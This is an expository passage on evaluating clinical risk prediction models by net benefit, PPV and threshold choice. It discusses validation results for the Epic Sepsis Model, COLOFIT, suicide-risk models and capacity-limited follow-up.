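ADNEX flagged 65% of the women with a PPV of 72%, so its net benefit is 0.65 × (0.72 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, which again comes to about 0.44. Under this formula, a model is better than acting on no one whenever its PPV is higher than the threshold probability. Net benefit also depends on how many people the model flags, so a model with a high PPV may have little net benefit if it flags few people.

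Using the model is better than acting on everyone only if the share of cases among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold probability. Among the 316 women ADNEX did not flag, 20 (6.3%) had cancer, which is below the 10% threshold. This was the harder of the two conditions for ADNEX to meet, because nearly half the women had cancer and surgeons could justify advanced surgery for all of them. In population screening, prevalence is usually well below the threshold, so the harder condition is getting PPV above it.

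Miscalibration can violate either condition. Suppose a service with a 10% threshold scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a true risk of 15%, 800 have a risk of 6% and the rest have a risk of 1%. An accurate model flags the 200, with a PPV of 15%. A model that doubles every risk also flags the 800, since it puts their risk at 12%, and the PPV falls to 7.8%. Because that is below the threshold, the service would do better to follow up no one, even though both models have the same AUC. Hoessly explains that this failure is most likely when the threshold is above the prevalence.

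A model that underestimates risk leaves too many cases among the people it doesn't flag. This is most likely to matter when the threshold is below the prevalence, as it is for ADNEX. If all its risk estimates were divided by 100, ADNEX would flag none of the cancers, and its net benefit would be 0, compared with 0.43 if everyone had advanced surgery.

A model doesn't need perfect calibration to lead to the right decisions. Hoessly gives the example of a model that predicts risks of 80% and 20% for two groups whose true risks are 90% and 10%. At any threshold between 20% and 80%, these predictions lead to the same decisions as the true risks would.

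Nor does good calibration overall protect every group of patients. In another of Hoessly's examples, the threshold is 50% and a model gives a risk of either 80% or 20% to each of 50 men and 50 women:

| Predicted risk | Men | True risk in men | Women | True risk in women | True risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% | 20% |

The predictions match the true risks overall, and the model is better than treating everyone or no one. But the men it flags have a risk of only 40%, so treating no men would be better than following the model. The women it doesn't flag have a risk of 60%, so treating all women would be better too. An evaluator would find this only by calculating the share of cases above and below the threshold separately for men and women.

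### Average and marginal PPV

PPV is an average over everyone a model flags, so it can make a low threshold look better than it is. In the example of 10,000 people, threshold A flags 1,070 people and has a PPV of 7.5%. Threshold B would also flag 248 of them, and 20% of those 248 have the disease. The other 822 include only 30 cases, so the marginal PPV of moving from B to A is 3.6%.

A adds about 26 false positives for each extra case it finds, so it is the better choice only for a service with a threshold probability below about 3.6%. The table gives each option's net benefit in true positives per 10,000 people.

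| Threshold probability | False positives accepted per true positive | Threshold A | Threshold B | Follow up everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 70 | 48 | 0 |
| 3% | about 32 | 49 | 44 | −206 |
| 5% | 19 | 28 | 40 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | −30 | 28 | −1,000 |

At a threshold probability of 5%, A's average PPV is above the threshold and its net benefit is positive, so using A is better than following up no one. B is better still, because the 822 extra people followed up under A have a risk below 5% as a group. A service that looked only at A's average PPV would follow them all up, even though the harms would outweigh the benefits by the service's own weighting. At 3%, the threshold NICE chose for cancer referrals, A is better than B.

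The marginal PPV of 3.6% is also an average across 822 people whose risks differ. If the model gives well-calibrated risks, the service can avoid this problem by setting its operating threshold equal to its threshold probability. The lowest-risk person it flags then has a risk just high enough to justify follow-up. A points score doesn't give a risk directly, so the service would need to know the share of cases at each score.

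The ROC curve provides another way to find the best operating threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, showed that net benefit is highest where the slope of the curve reaches a value set by the prevalence, p, and the threshold probability:

Slope = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

From B to A, sensitivity rises by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 8, a slope of 3.75. With a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives 3.75 when t is about 3.6%, the same break-even point as before. A service with a higher threshold probability needs a steeper slope, so it should use B.

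The symptom-based referral rules that Nicholson and colleagues describe can have the same problem. A symptom with an overall PPV of 3% could indicate a risk of 1% in a younger patient and 6% in an older one, and a rule that ignored age would refer both.

### The Youden index and sensitivity targets

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0.70 for threshold A and 0.48 for threshold B, so a researcher using it would choose A without mentioning harms or benefits.

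The index does contain an exchange rate, though, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the example, a point of sensitivity is one case and a point of specificity is 99 healthy people, so choosing A by this method means accepting up to 99 false positives for each extra case found. In general, using the index amounts to setting the threshold probability equal to the prevalence. At that threshold, net benefit is the prevalence multiplied by the index, which is why the 1% row of the table shows 70 and 48.

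*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 study, describes the index as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives. That is true only when half the people have the condition. The prevalence for ADNEX was 49%, so using the index would mean counting one needless advanced operation as about as bad as one missed cancer, which implies a risk threshold of about 50%. The thresholds that clinicians considered reasonable for ADNEX were all lower.

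The exchange rate also changes when a test is used in a population with a different prevalence, even if the harms of each error stay the same. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (2010) therefore argues that researchers should state their own cost ratio instead of using the index by default. According to *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025), Youden recognised that the importance of each error depends on the setting: missed cases are especially serious when delaying treatment affects the disease, while false positives use resources meant for people who are ill.

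Fixed sensitivity targets have a similar flaw, for the reason Van Calster and colleagues gave in criticising partial AUC. In the example, raising sensitivity from 80% at threshold A to 90% would find 10 more cases and add roughly 4,450 false positives, or about 445 for each extra case. With the same ROC curve and a prevalence of 10%, it would add about 40 for each extra case. A committee that set the same target for both groups would be valuing a case in the lower-prevalence group about 11 times as highly as a case in the other, probably without realising it.

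### Who sets the exchange rate

Calculating net benefit requires an explicit value judgement about harms and benefits. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a 2024 guide to external validation, recommends choosing the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups. It adds that a range of thresholds will often be needed, because a single one is unlikely to suit every clinic and patient.

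Patients may accept far more false positives than clinicians do. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (2016) reports that 87% of patients said they would want a cancer test if they had hypothetical symptoms carrying a 1% risk, which would mean accepting 99 false positives for each cancer. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) cites evidence that women would accept 500 false positive mammograms for one extra cancer detected, equivalent to a threshold of 0.2%. At that threshold, the service in the example should follow up all 10,000 people instead of using its model to select them.

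These figures are weak evidence for a threshold of 1% or less. In the willingness-to-pay study, the share who wanted a test rose only from 87% to 89% as the risk went from 1% to 10%, so the risk hardly affected most people's answers. The rise was larger for colonoscopy, from 81% to 89%, which suggests that people take risk into account when a test is unpleasant. The participants also answered for themselves and had no reason to consider the other patients who would wait longer for the same scanner. A service with few follow-up places may need a higher threshold than its patients would choose.

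Vickers and colleagues argue that a model is useless for making decisions if nobody knows what threshold to use. If a model puts a man's risk of high-grade cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, it can't help him decide on a biopsy. A clinic that uses the model has to set a threshold, so this is a good reply to anyone who would use AUC instead because the right threshold is unknown. But it doesn't show that people choose their thresholds well. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) warns that guideline writers favour memorable round numbers, which can expose patients to avoidable risk when the best threshold is somewhere else.

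The threshold also has to reflect the harms and benefits of a specific action in a specific setting. Otherwise, Hoessly cautions, net benefit becomes arbitrary. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) tested a model that predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive care patients. The decision curve suggested that using the model was better than treating everyone or no one as high risk. Yet nearly 70% of the patients it flagged survived, and the researchers warn that such predictions could make staff give up on patients too early. Their curve did not account for that harm, and they advise against using the threshold to limit treatment. A PPV of about 30% would be very good for prompting a closer look at a patient but dangerous for deciding to withdraw life support.

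Even when patients agree on what action to consider, they may weigh its harms and benefits differently. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with young children, who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. If decision curves show that one model is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, the clinic can use it for both men without deciding whose preference is right. If two models' curves cross within that range, the choice depends on which patients the clinic sees.

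Reading the curve this way assumes that the model works equally well for people with different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, give the example of patients with liver disease, for whom statins may be appropriate only at a higher cardiovascular risk than for others. If the model were less accurate for these patients, calculating its net benefit from all patients would overestimate it at higher thresholds.

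### Decisions that are not yes or no

Doctors often use one risk estimate for several decisions. A cardiovascular risk score can guide lifestyle advice, referral to a smoking cessation programme, statins and the frequency of check-ups, each with its own threshold. A true positive isn't worth the same for each decision, so adding up the net benefits directly would be wrong. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest converting them to a common scale first. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many cardiovascular events as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much.

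Continuous net benefit extends this to a whole range of thresholds:

Continuous net benefit = ∫ w(t) × [TP(t) ÷ t − FP(t) ÷ (1 − t)] dt

TP(t) and FP(t) are the shares of everyone screened who are true and false positives at threshold t. The weight, w(t), reflects how much decisions at that threshold matter. It equals 1 ÷ (1/B + 1/H), where B is the benefit of catching a case and H is the harm of a false positive, so it is large only when both are large.

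Other researchers had proposed using the area under the decision curve when patients have different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that this assumes every true positive is worth the same. They imagine one group of patients for whom treatment makes little difference, with a threshold of 10%, and a frail group for whom it is a matter of life and death, with a threshold of 11%. An ordinary average would give both groups equal weight. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) builds points scores by maximising a weighted sum of net benefits, and the same concern applies if the thresholds in that sum represent patients who stand to gain different amounts.

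Measures with no stated threshold can also contain weights. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, is equivalent to a continuous net benefit whose weights peak at a threshold of 50%. Most medical decisions have much lower thresholds, because missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested their measure on data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of cardiovascular disease. They compared a full risk model, the same model reduced to a high or low result, a model with fewer predictors, and a simple rule based on four risk markers. After talking to a clinician, they chose weights for lifestyle advice and monitoring that rose between thresholds of 5% and 10%.

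| True positives per 100 people | Continuous net benefit, lifestyle and monitoring | Net benefit at 10%, statins |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| High or low result only | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Fewer predictors | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Four-marker rule | 7.3 | 6.7 |

Continuous net benefit made little difference to the ranking, and neither did replacing the chosen weights with equal ones. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say this is partly because the models kept a consistent order across the relevant thresholds, and they expect larger differences when the curves cross or the range of thresholds is wider. They recommend continuous net benefit only alongside the decision curve, and advise against it when nobody can reasonably estimate the weights. A service that refers people for one kind of follow-up will rarely need it.

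### Sampling error

Net benefit is estimated from a sample of patients, so a model could look better than the alternatives by chance. Hoessly therefore recommends plotting confidence bands around decision curves. Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence intervals should not affect the choice of strategy. They give the example of someone hurrying home for an appointment who can take a bus route that averages 30 minutes or one that averages 35. The traveller has to take one of them, so it makes sense to choose the faster route whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

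The argument works for a doctor deciding about a patient today. A hospital considering buying a model can often wait for more data, and needs to know how likely the next study is to reverse the result. For ADNEX, the comparison with advanced surgery for everyone depends on the cancer rate among unflagged women, which was 6.3%. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 4.1% to 9.6%, with its upper end just below the 10% threshold. With half as many women and the same proportions, it would run from about 3.5% to 11.3%. Based on the estimate, ADNEX would still be the better choice, but the study could not have ruled out that advanced surgery for every woman was better.

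Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that these intervals don't include uncertainty about the threshold. For ADNEX, that uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error. Clinicians' views of a reasonable threshold ranged from 5% to 40%, which means they would accept anywhere from 19 down to 1.5 needless operations per cancer.

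## What validation studies found when they counted alerts and referrals

Once a model has an operating threshold, researchers can apply the model to past patients' records and count how many people it would have flagged and how many of those had the disease. This takes few resources and does not affect any patient's care. The results have often been less impressive than the model's AUC.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

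Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63. At a score of 6, the threshold Michigan Medicine had adopted from within Epic's recommended range, the counts work out as follows:

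| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, compared with a sepsis rate of 7% in the whole group. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. Some press reports said 15, which doesn't fit the counts.

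Doctors had also recognised many of these cases without the model. Only 183 of the 843 flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 patients, with or without sepsis, for every one whose treatment an alert might have speeded up. The 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases, not 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed, as news reports said. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics. Adding the other 40% to the 183 gives about 870 patients who were treated late, and the model flagged roughly a fifth of them.

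The figure of eight assumes that staff evaluate each patient once, when the score first reaches the threshold, and that sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a success. If staff reassessed patients at every high score and counted only sepsis that began within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case. With a new score every 15 minutes, a patient whose score stays high for the two days before sepsis begins generates 192 high scores, and only the last 16 come within four hours of its onset. A patient who never develops sepsis but whose score stays high for two days adds 192 false alarms.

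Epic objected to the threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying the researchers used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. According to Epic, doctors and ward nurses would need a higher threshold, and each hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

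Epic was right that different teams need different thresholds, but changing the threshold can't make up for a model that ranks patients poorly. Michigan Medicine had chosen this threshold for its own use, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one.

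Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told interviewers that Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and had dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team identified sepsis by public health surveillance criteria, or by diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. It also discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

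A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 adults shows how much this timing matters. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Alerts based on those orders would rarely tell the doctors anything new.

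Results elsewhere varied but were not much better overall. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found sepsis in 31% of the visits with an alert at two county emergency departments in Texas, but the PPV was only 7.6% within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes. TechTarget reports that a review of studies up to August 2025 found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model.

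### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) collected the second version's live scores from 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four US health systems that had retrained it. They set the threshold in each system so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases.

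| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits flagged (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Number needed to evaluate per score: sepsis later in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
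| Sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The new model ranks patients clearly better than the first version did. Wong and colleagues ran both models on the same patients, and at 60% sensitivity the new one's PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Both models find the same number of cases at that sensitivity, so the higher PPV means fewer false alarms. The new model also did better than the old one when the researchers used only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUC that was still 0.80 to 0.90.

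AUC remained a poor guide to PPV. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The short time horizons also still require many evaluations, 24 to 69 for each case of sepsis in the next four hours.

The threshold scores may matter most to a hospital about to start using the model. To reach 60% sensitivity, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

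The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

A single threshold can also distribute alerts very unevenly within a hospital. Tuttle and colleagues' Boston study, which used the version without local retraining and a threshold of 25, reported results by age. The model flagged about 1% of patients under 34 and, by calculation from the study's figures, about 35% of those over 69. The older group made up a quarter of hospitalisations but about 60% of those flagged, so a ward for older people can expect a much higher alert rate than the hospital as a whole. The model's AUC was also lower for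 patients over 69, at 0.75 compared with 0.86 for all patients.

### COLOFIT and referrals at equal cancers found

In the UK, GPs use a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample, to decide which patients with bowel symptoms need urgent investigation for cancer. The usual cut-off is 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. At that cut-off, the test detects about 90% of cancers, but about 10 in 11 people who score above it don't have cancer, and most of them are sent for a colonoscopy or a similar examination.

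The COLOFIT model combines the FIT result with age, sex and two routine blood measurements, the platelet count and the average size of red blood cells. Crooks, West and colleagues (2025) developed it in *COLOFIT* with data from Nottingham. At a risk threshold of 0.6%, it required about 20% fewer investigations than FIT alone and found a similar number of cancers. They predicted it might avoid more than 4,500 colonoscopies a year for every 100,000 people with symptoms.

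Tamm, Shine and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model*, using data from 51,477 patients in Oxfordshire, 659 of whom were diagnosed with bowel cancer within 180 days. Tamm and at least one colleague had also worked on the original study. The team adjusted COLOFIT's threshold until it found exactly as many cancers as FIT did at its usual cut-off, then compared how many people each would refer. Without this step, a model can appear to save referrals only because it misses more cancers.

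When two tests find the same number of cancers, the change in referrals depends only on their PPVs:

Change in referrals = (PPV of FIT ÷ PPV of COLOFIT) − 1

In Oxford these were about 9.3% and 10.1%, so COLOFIT would have reduced referrals by 7.5%. That is about 900 fewer referrals per 100,000 people tested, a fifth of the Nottingham forecast. Tamm and colleagues note that nine earlier studies of similar models either found no improvement over FIT at equal sensitivity or did not make the comparison.

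The saving varied widely over time. The table also gives results for a fixed threshold of 0.64%, which matched FIT in the data used to build the model.

| Period | FIT positive | AUC, FIT | AUC, COLOFIT | Change in referrals, equal cancers found | Change in referrals, fixed threshold | Cancers gained or missed, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2017 to Feb 2020 | 8.8% | 0.925 | 0.936 | −1.8% | −1.2% | 0 |
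| Mar 2020 to Apr 2021 | 9.6% | 0.936 | 0.943 | −8.7% | −0.9% | +2 |
| May to Dec 2021 | 10.2% | 0.924 | 0.927 | −3.8% | −1.6% | +1 |
| Jan to Jun 2022 | 12.5% | 0.927 | 0.946 | −23.2% | −3.5% | +1 |
| Jul to Dec 2022 | 14.4% | 0.923 | 0.946 | −17.4% | −9.4% | +1 |
| Jan to Jun 2023 | 16.7% | 0.918 | 0.949 | +2.2% | −10.0% | −2 |

COLOFIT's advantage over FIT in AUC was largest in the first half of 2023, but this was also the only period in which it would have required more referrals than FIT to find the same number of cancers. Anyone choosing between the two by AUC would have expected COLOFIT to reduce referrals.

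Tamm and colleagues attribute much of the variation to changes in who took the test. Oxford GPs first used FIT for patients with low-risk symptoms. From July 2020, local guidance extended it to people with high-risk symptoms such as rectal bleeding, and the number of tests rose from fewer than 411 a month to more than 1,400 in most months. The share of positive results nearly doubled between the first period and the last. COLOFIT could therefore potentially rule out more people using their age, sex and blood tests, although the researchers say it still isn't clear which characteristics make those extra measurements useful.

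Results at the fixed threshold support this explanation. The saving stays between 1% and 2% while about a tenth of tests are positive, then rises to 10% as positive results become more common. Nottingham's saving rose similarly, from about 5% in the data used to build the model to 20% in newer data. The forecast of 4,500 colonoscopies fits the newer figure.

Population changes don't fully explain the larger swings in the equal-cancers column. Each period had only about 90 to 130 cancers, so the threshold that exactly matches FIT can depend on one or two of them. In early 2022, a threshold of 0.68% would have avoided 5% of referrals and found one more cancer than FIT. Raising it to 1.28% would have missed that extra cancer but avoided 23% of referrals. In early 2023, FIT found an unusually high share of cancers, 84 of 91, and COLOFIT could match it only by lowering its threshold to 0.47%.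 This found two more cancers than the fixed threshold but required 168 more referrals.

Small changes in threshold have large effects because most people with symptoms have very low scores. In the Nottingham data, 83% scored below 1%. The published confidence intervals, such as 20% to 26% for the early 2022 saving, are probably too narrow because they appear to hold the threshold fixed instead of rematching the two tests in each resample.

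A clinic could not have used the matched thresholds, because setting them requires knowing in advance how many cancers FIT will find. Tamm and colleagues therefore simulated a clinic that sets its threshold using data from the previous period. Across the five periods they could test this way, COLOFIT would have led to 4,131 referrals in total, 14% fewer than the 4,830 with FIT, and three fewer detected cancers.

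Whether that is acceptable depends on how many unnecessary referrals a service will accept to avoid missing one cancer. The clinic would have avoided 233 referrals for each cancer missed. A service using NICE's 3% threshold, which implies accepting about 32 unnecessary referrals per cancer found, should prefer COLOFIT by a wide margin. A service that insisted on missing no more cancers than it does now would reject it. The same issue arises in East Lancashire, where COLOFIT at a 1% threshold referred 1,495 fewer people than FIT and missed eight more cancers. Tamm and colleagues rightly say that the saving would be smaller if both methods had to find the same number of cancers, but that requirement is itself a very cautious value judgement. Comparing only cancers also leaves out what else a colonoscopy can find. Patients consulted about such models stressed that they didn't want other bowel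 diseases to be missed, and the Oxford data had no structured record of polyps.

COLOFIT's calibration was poor too. Cancer was 52% more common in Oxford than the model predicted, mainly because FIT values were lower there than in Nottingham. Part of the difference came from the laboratory analysers, since Oxford's reported values only up to 400 micrograms and Nottingham's went up to about 69,000. For a patient with a true value of 5,000, Oxford's cap could lower the predicted risk from 46% to 26%. This would hardly affect referrals, because both figures are far above the threshold.

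Tamm and colleagues recommend that a new clinic test COLOFIT on its own data before using it. If a clinic can't do this, they suggest using the model only where at least 17% of FIT results are positive and 1.3% to 1.6% of patients have cancer. None of the six Oxford periods met both conditions. The Nottingham data used to build the model met both, but the reduction in referrals there was only about 5%, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee a large reduction.

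### Suicide-risk models

Suicide is much rarer than sepsis in hospital or bowel cancer in people with symptoms, so its prediction is a harder test of PPV. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Where a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients. These are the averages from cohort studies, which follow a group of patients and see who is affected:

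| Outcome | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

People flagged as at risk of self-harm are far more likely than average to harm themselves, but five in six of them won't do so within a year. More than half of the people who harm themselves in that year were never flagged.

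Even the 6% for suicide is optimistic for most services, because it assumes that 0.7% of patients die by suicide within a year. In three of the four largest suicide studies in the review, the PPV was 0.3% over 90 days. One of them, by Simon and colleagues (2018), covered 3.6 million records of people attending mental health clinics. The top 5% of risk scores included 48% of the suicides, which is a strong ranking result, but more than 99% of the nearly 160,000 records the model flagged were false positives.

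Spittal and colleagues calculated what a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the averages they found, would achieve in different groups:

| Group and outcome over one year | Prevalence | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
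| After hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Clinicians usually need to know about the next few days or weeks, when fewer events occur, so the last figure is less useful than it looks. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks.

Some published PPVs are much higher because they come from case-control studies, which compare people already known to have harmed themselves with people who haven't, often in roughly equal numbers. Edgcomb and colleagues (2023) got a PPV of 90% when they tested a model on 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom were cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 18% at the 2.1% prevalence that the review uses for self-harm. The average AUC for self-harm was also higher in case-control studies (0.93) than in cohort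 studies (0.80). The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. The case against using them is strong for admission to a psychiatric hospital, because at a PPV of 6%, a hospital that admitted everyone flagged would admit about 16 people who were not going to die by suicide for each one who was.

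A low PPV may matter less when the response is cheap and does little harm, such as a phone call. A simulation study that the review discusses found that contacting flagged patients and following them up could be cost-effective if the model had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of at least 17%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. The average cohort model in the review meets both requirements.

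Spittal and colleagues object that a high threshold limits help to a few people, while most of those who go on to harm themselves score below it and miss help that might have worked. They also worry that a low score can falsely reassure staff and distract them from basic care. They want every patient treated in hospital after self-harm to have a proper assessment and effective aftercare, as NICE also recommends.

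Their argument is convincing for that group, because a hospital that can offer aftercare to everyone would be using the model only to leave people out. It is less convincing for a health system that has millions of patients and can't call them all. If the alternative is to call nobody, a model that misses half the cases could still help the other half, provided the calls work. At a PPV of 0.3%, staff would contact about 330 people for each one who would otherwise die by suicide in the next 90 days. If calls prevented one in ten of those deaths, staff would make about 3,300 calls for each life saved. Some services might consider that worthwhile, but the one-in-ten figure is an assumption that a validation study can't test.

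### Errors and reactions in the records

All of these counts depend on the records being right about who had the disease. The study of Epic's second version counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert about a patient with untreated sepsis would be recorded as a false alarm. In the COLOFIT study, patients with a FIT result above 10 were more likely to be investigated, so doctors were more likely to find their cancers within 180 days. Some cancers in patients below the cut-off may have gone undiagnosed, which would make FIT look more sensitive than it was and could hide cancers that COLOFIT would have caught. Extending the follow-up to a year made little difference where the researchers could check, but that doesn't rule out cancers that took longer to appear.

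Once staff can see the alerts, their responses change the records. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and turn a false alarm into a correct prediction. It could also lead to treatment that stops an infection from becoming sepsis, in which case the record would show a false alarm even though the alert had worked. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, since the second version was live in all four of their health systems. They found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed since its introduction, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the two effects could also partly cancel out.

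Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because the model ran silently, with its scores hidden from staff. But a silent test can't show how staff would respond to alerts. They might ignore most of them after a week of false alarms, or check every flagged patient and have less time for the others.

Old records also cannot show whether follow-up would have helped. Epic and its critics agree that the first model flagged 183 sepsis patients at Michigan who had not received antibiotics in time. Nobody knows how many of them would have been treated sooner if a doctor had seen the alert, or how many would have done better as a result.

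## What simulations and economic models show when follow-up is limited

The earlier net benefit calculations assume that a service follows up everyone it flags, but many services can't. Suppose the service that scores 10,000 people a year has only 400 follow-up places. Threshold A flags 1,070 people, 80 of whom have the disease. If staff call them in random order, they will find about 30 cases before the places run out. Threshold B flags only 248 people, which leaves 152 places unused, but staff will find 50 cases.

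### Ranking the queue

The service can find more cases by flagging people at threshold A and calling those with the highest scores first. The first 248 places then go to the people above threshold B, which yields the same 50 cases. The other 152 places go to people between the two thresholds, a group with a marginal PPV of 3.6%, which yields five or six more.

| | People followed up | Cases found | Net benefit per 10,000, threshold probability 3% | Net benefit per 10,000, threshold probability 5% |
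|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A, random order | 400 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Threshold B | 248 | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| Threshold A, highest risk first | 400 | 56 | 45 | 37 |

At a threshold probability of 3%, filling every place is slightly better than stopping at B. At 5%, leaving the 152 places empty is better. A service that ranks its queue should therefore stop at its threshold probability, even if it has places left.

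Patients arrive at a real clinic a few at a time, so the clinic can't sort a whole year's patients before it sees the first one. Some patients leave before anyone reaches them, and a follow-up place left unused one day can't be saved for the next.

### Realised net benefit

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term realised net benefit for the net benefit that a service can achieve within its limits. The calculation starts with everyone the model flags at the chosen threshold, removes those for whom there is no place, true and false positives alike, and applies the net benefit formula to the rest. A case without a place counts as missed, even though the model flagged it correctly.

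The case studies use a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care. The hospital has only three beds available, which is an absolute constraint. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model scores 100 patients and flags ten at a threshold probability of 20%, and that five of the ten need intensive care. At that threshold, four false positives cancel out one true positive.

| | Patients admitted | Need intensive care | Do not need it | Net benefit per 100 patients |
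|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on beds | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Three beds, random order | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Three beds, highest risk first | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.25 |
| Three beds and two converted surgical beds | 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.65 |

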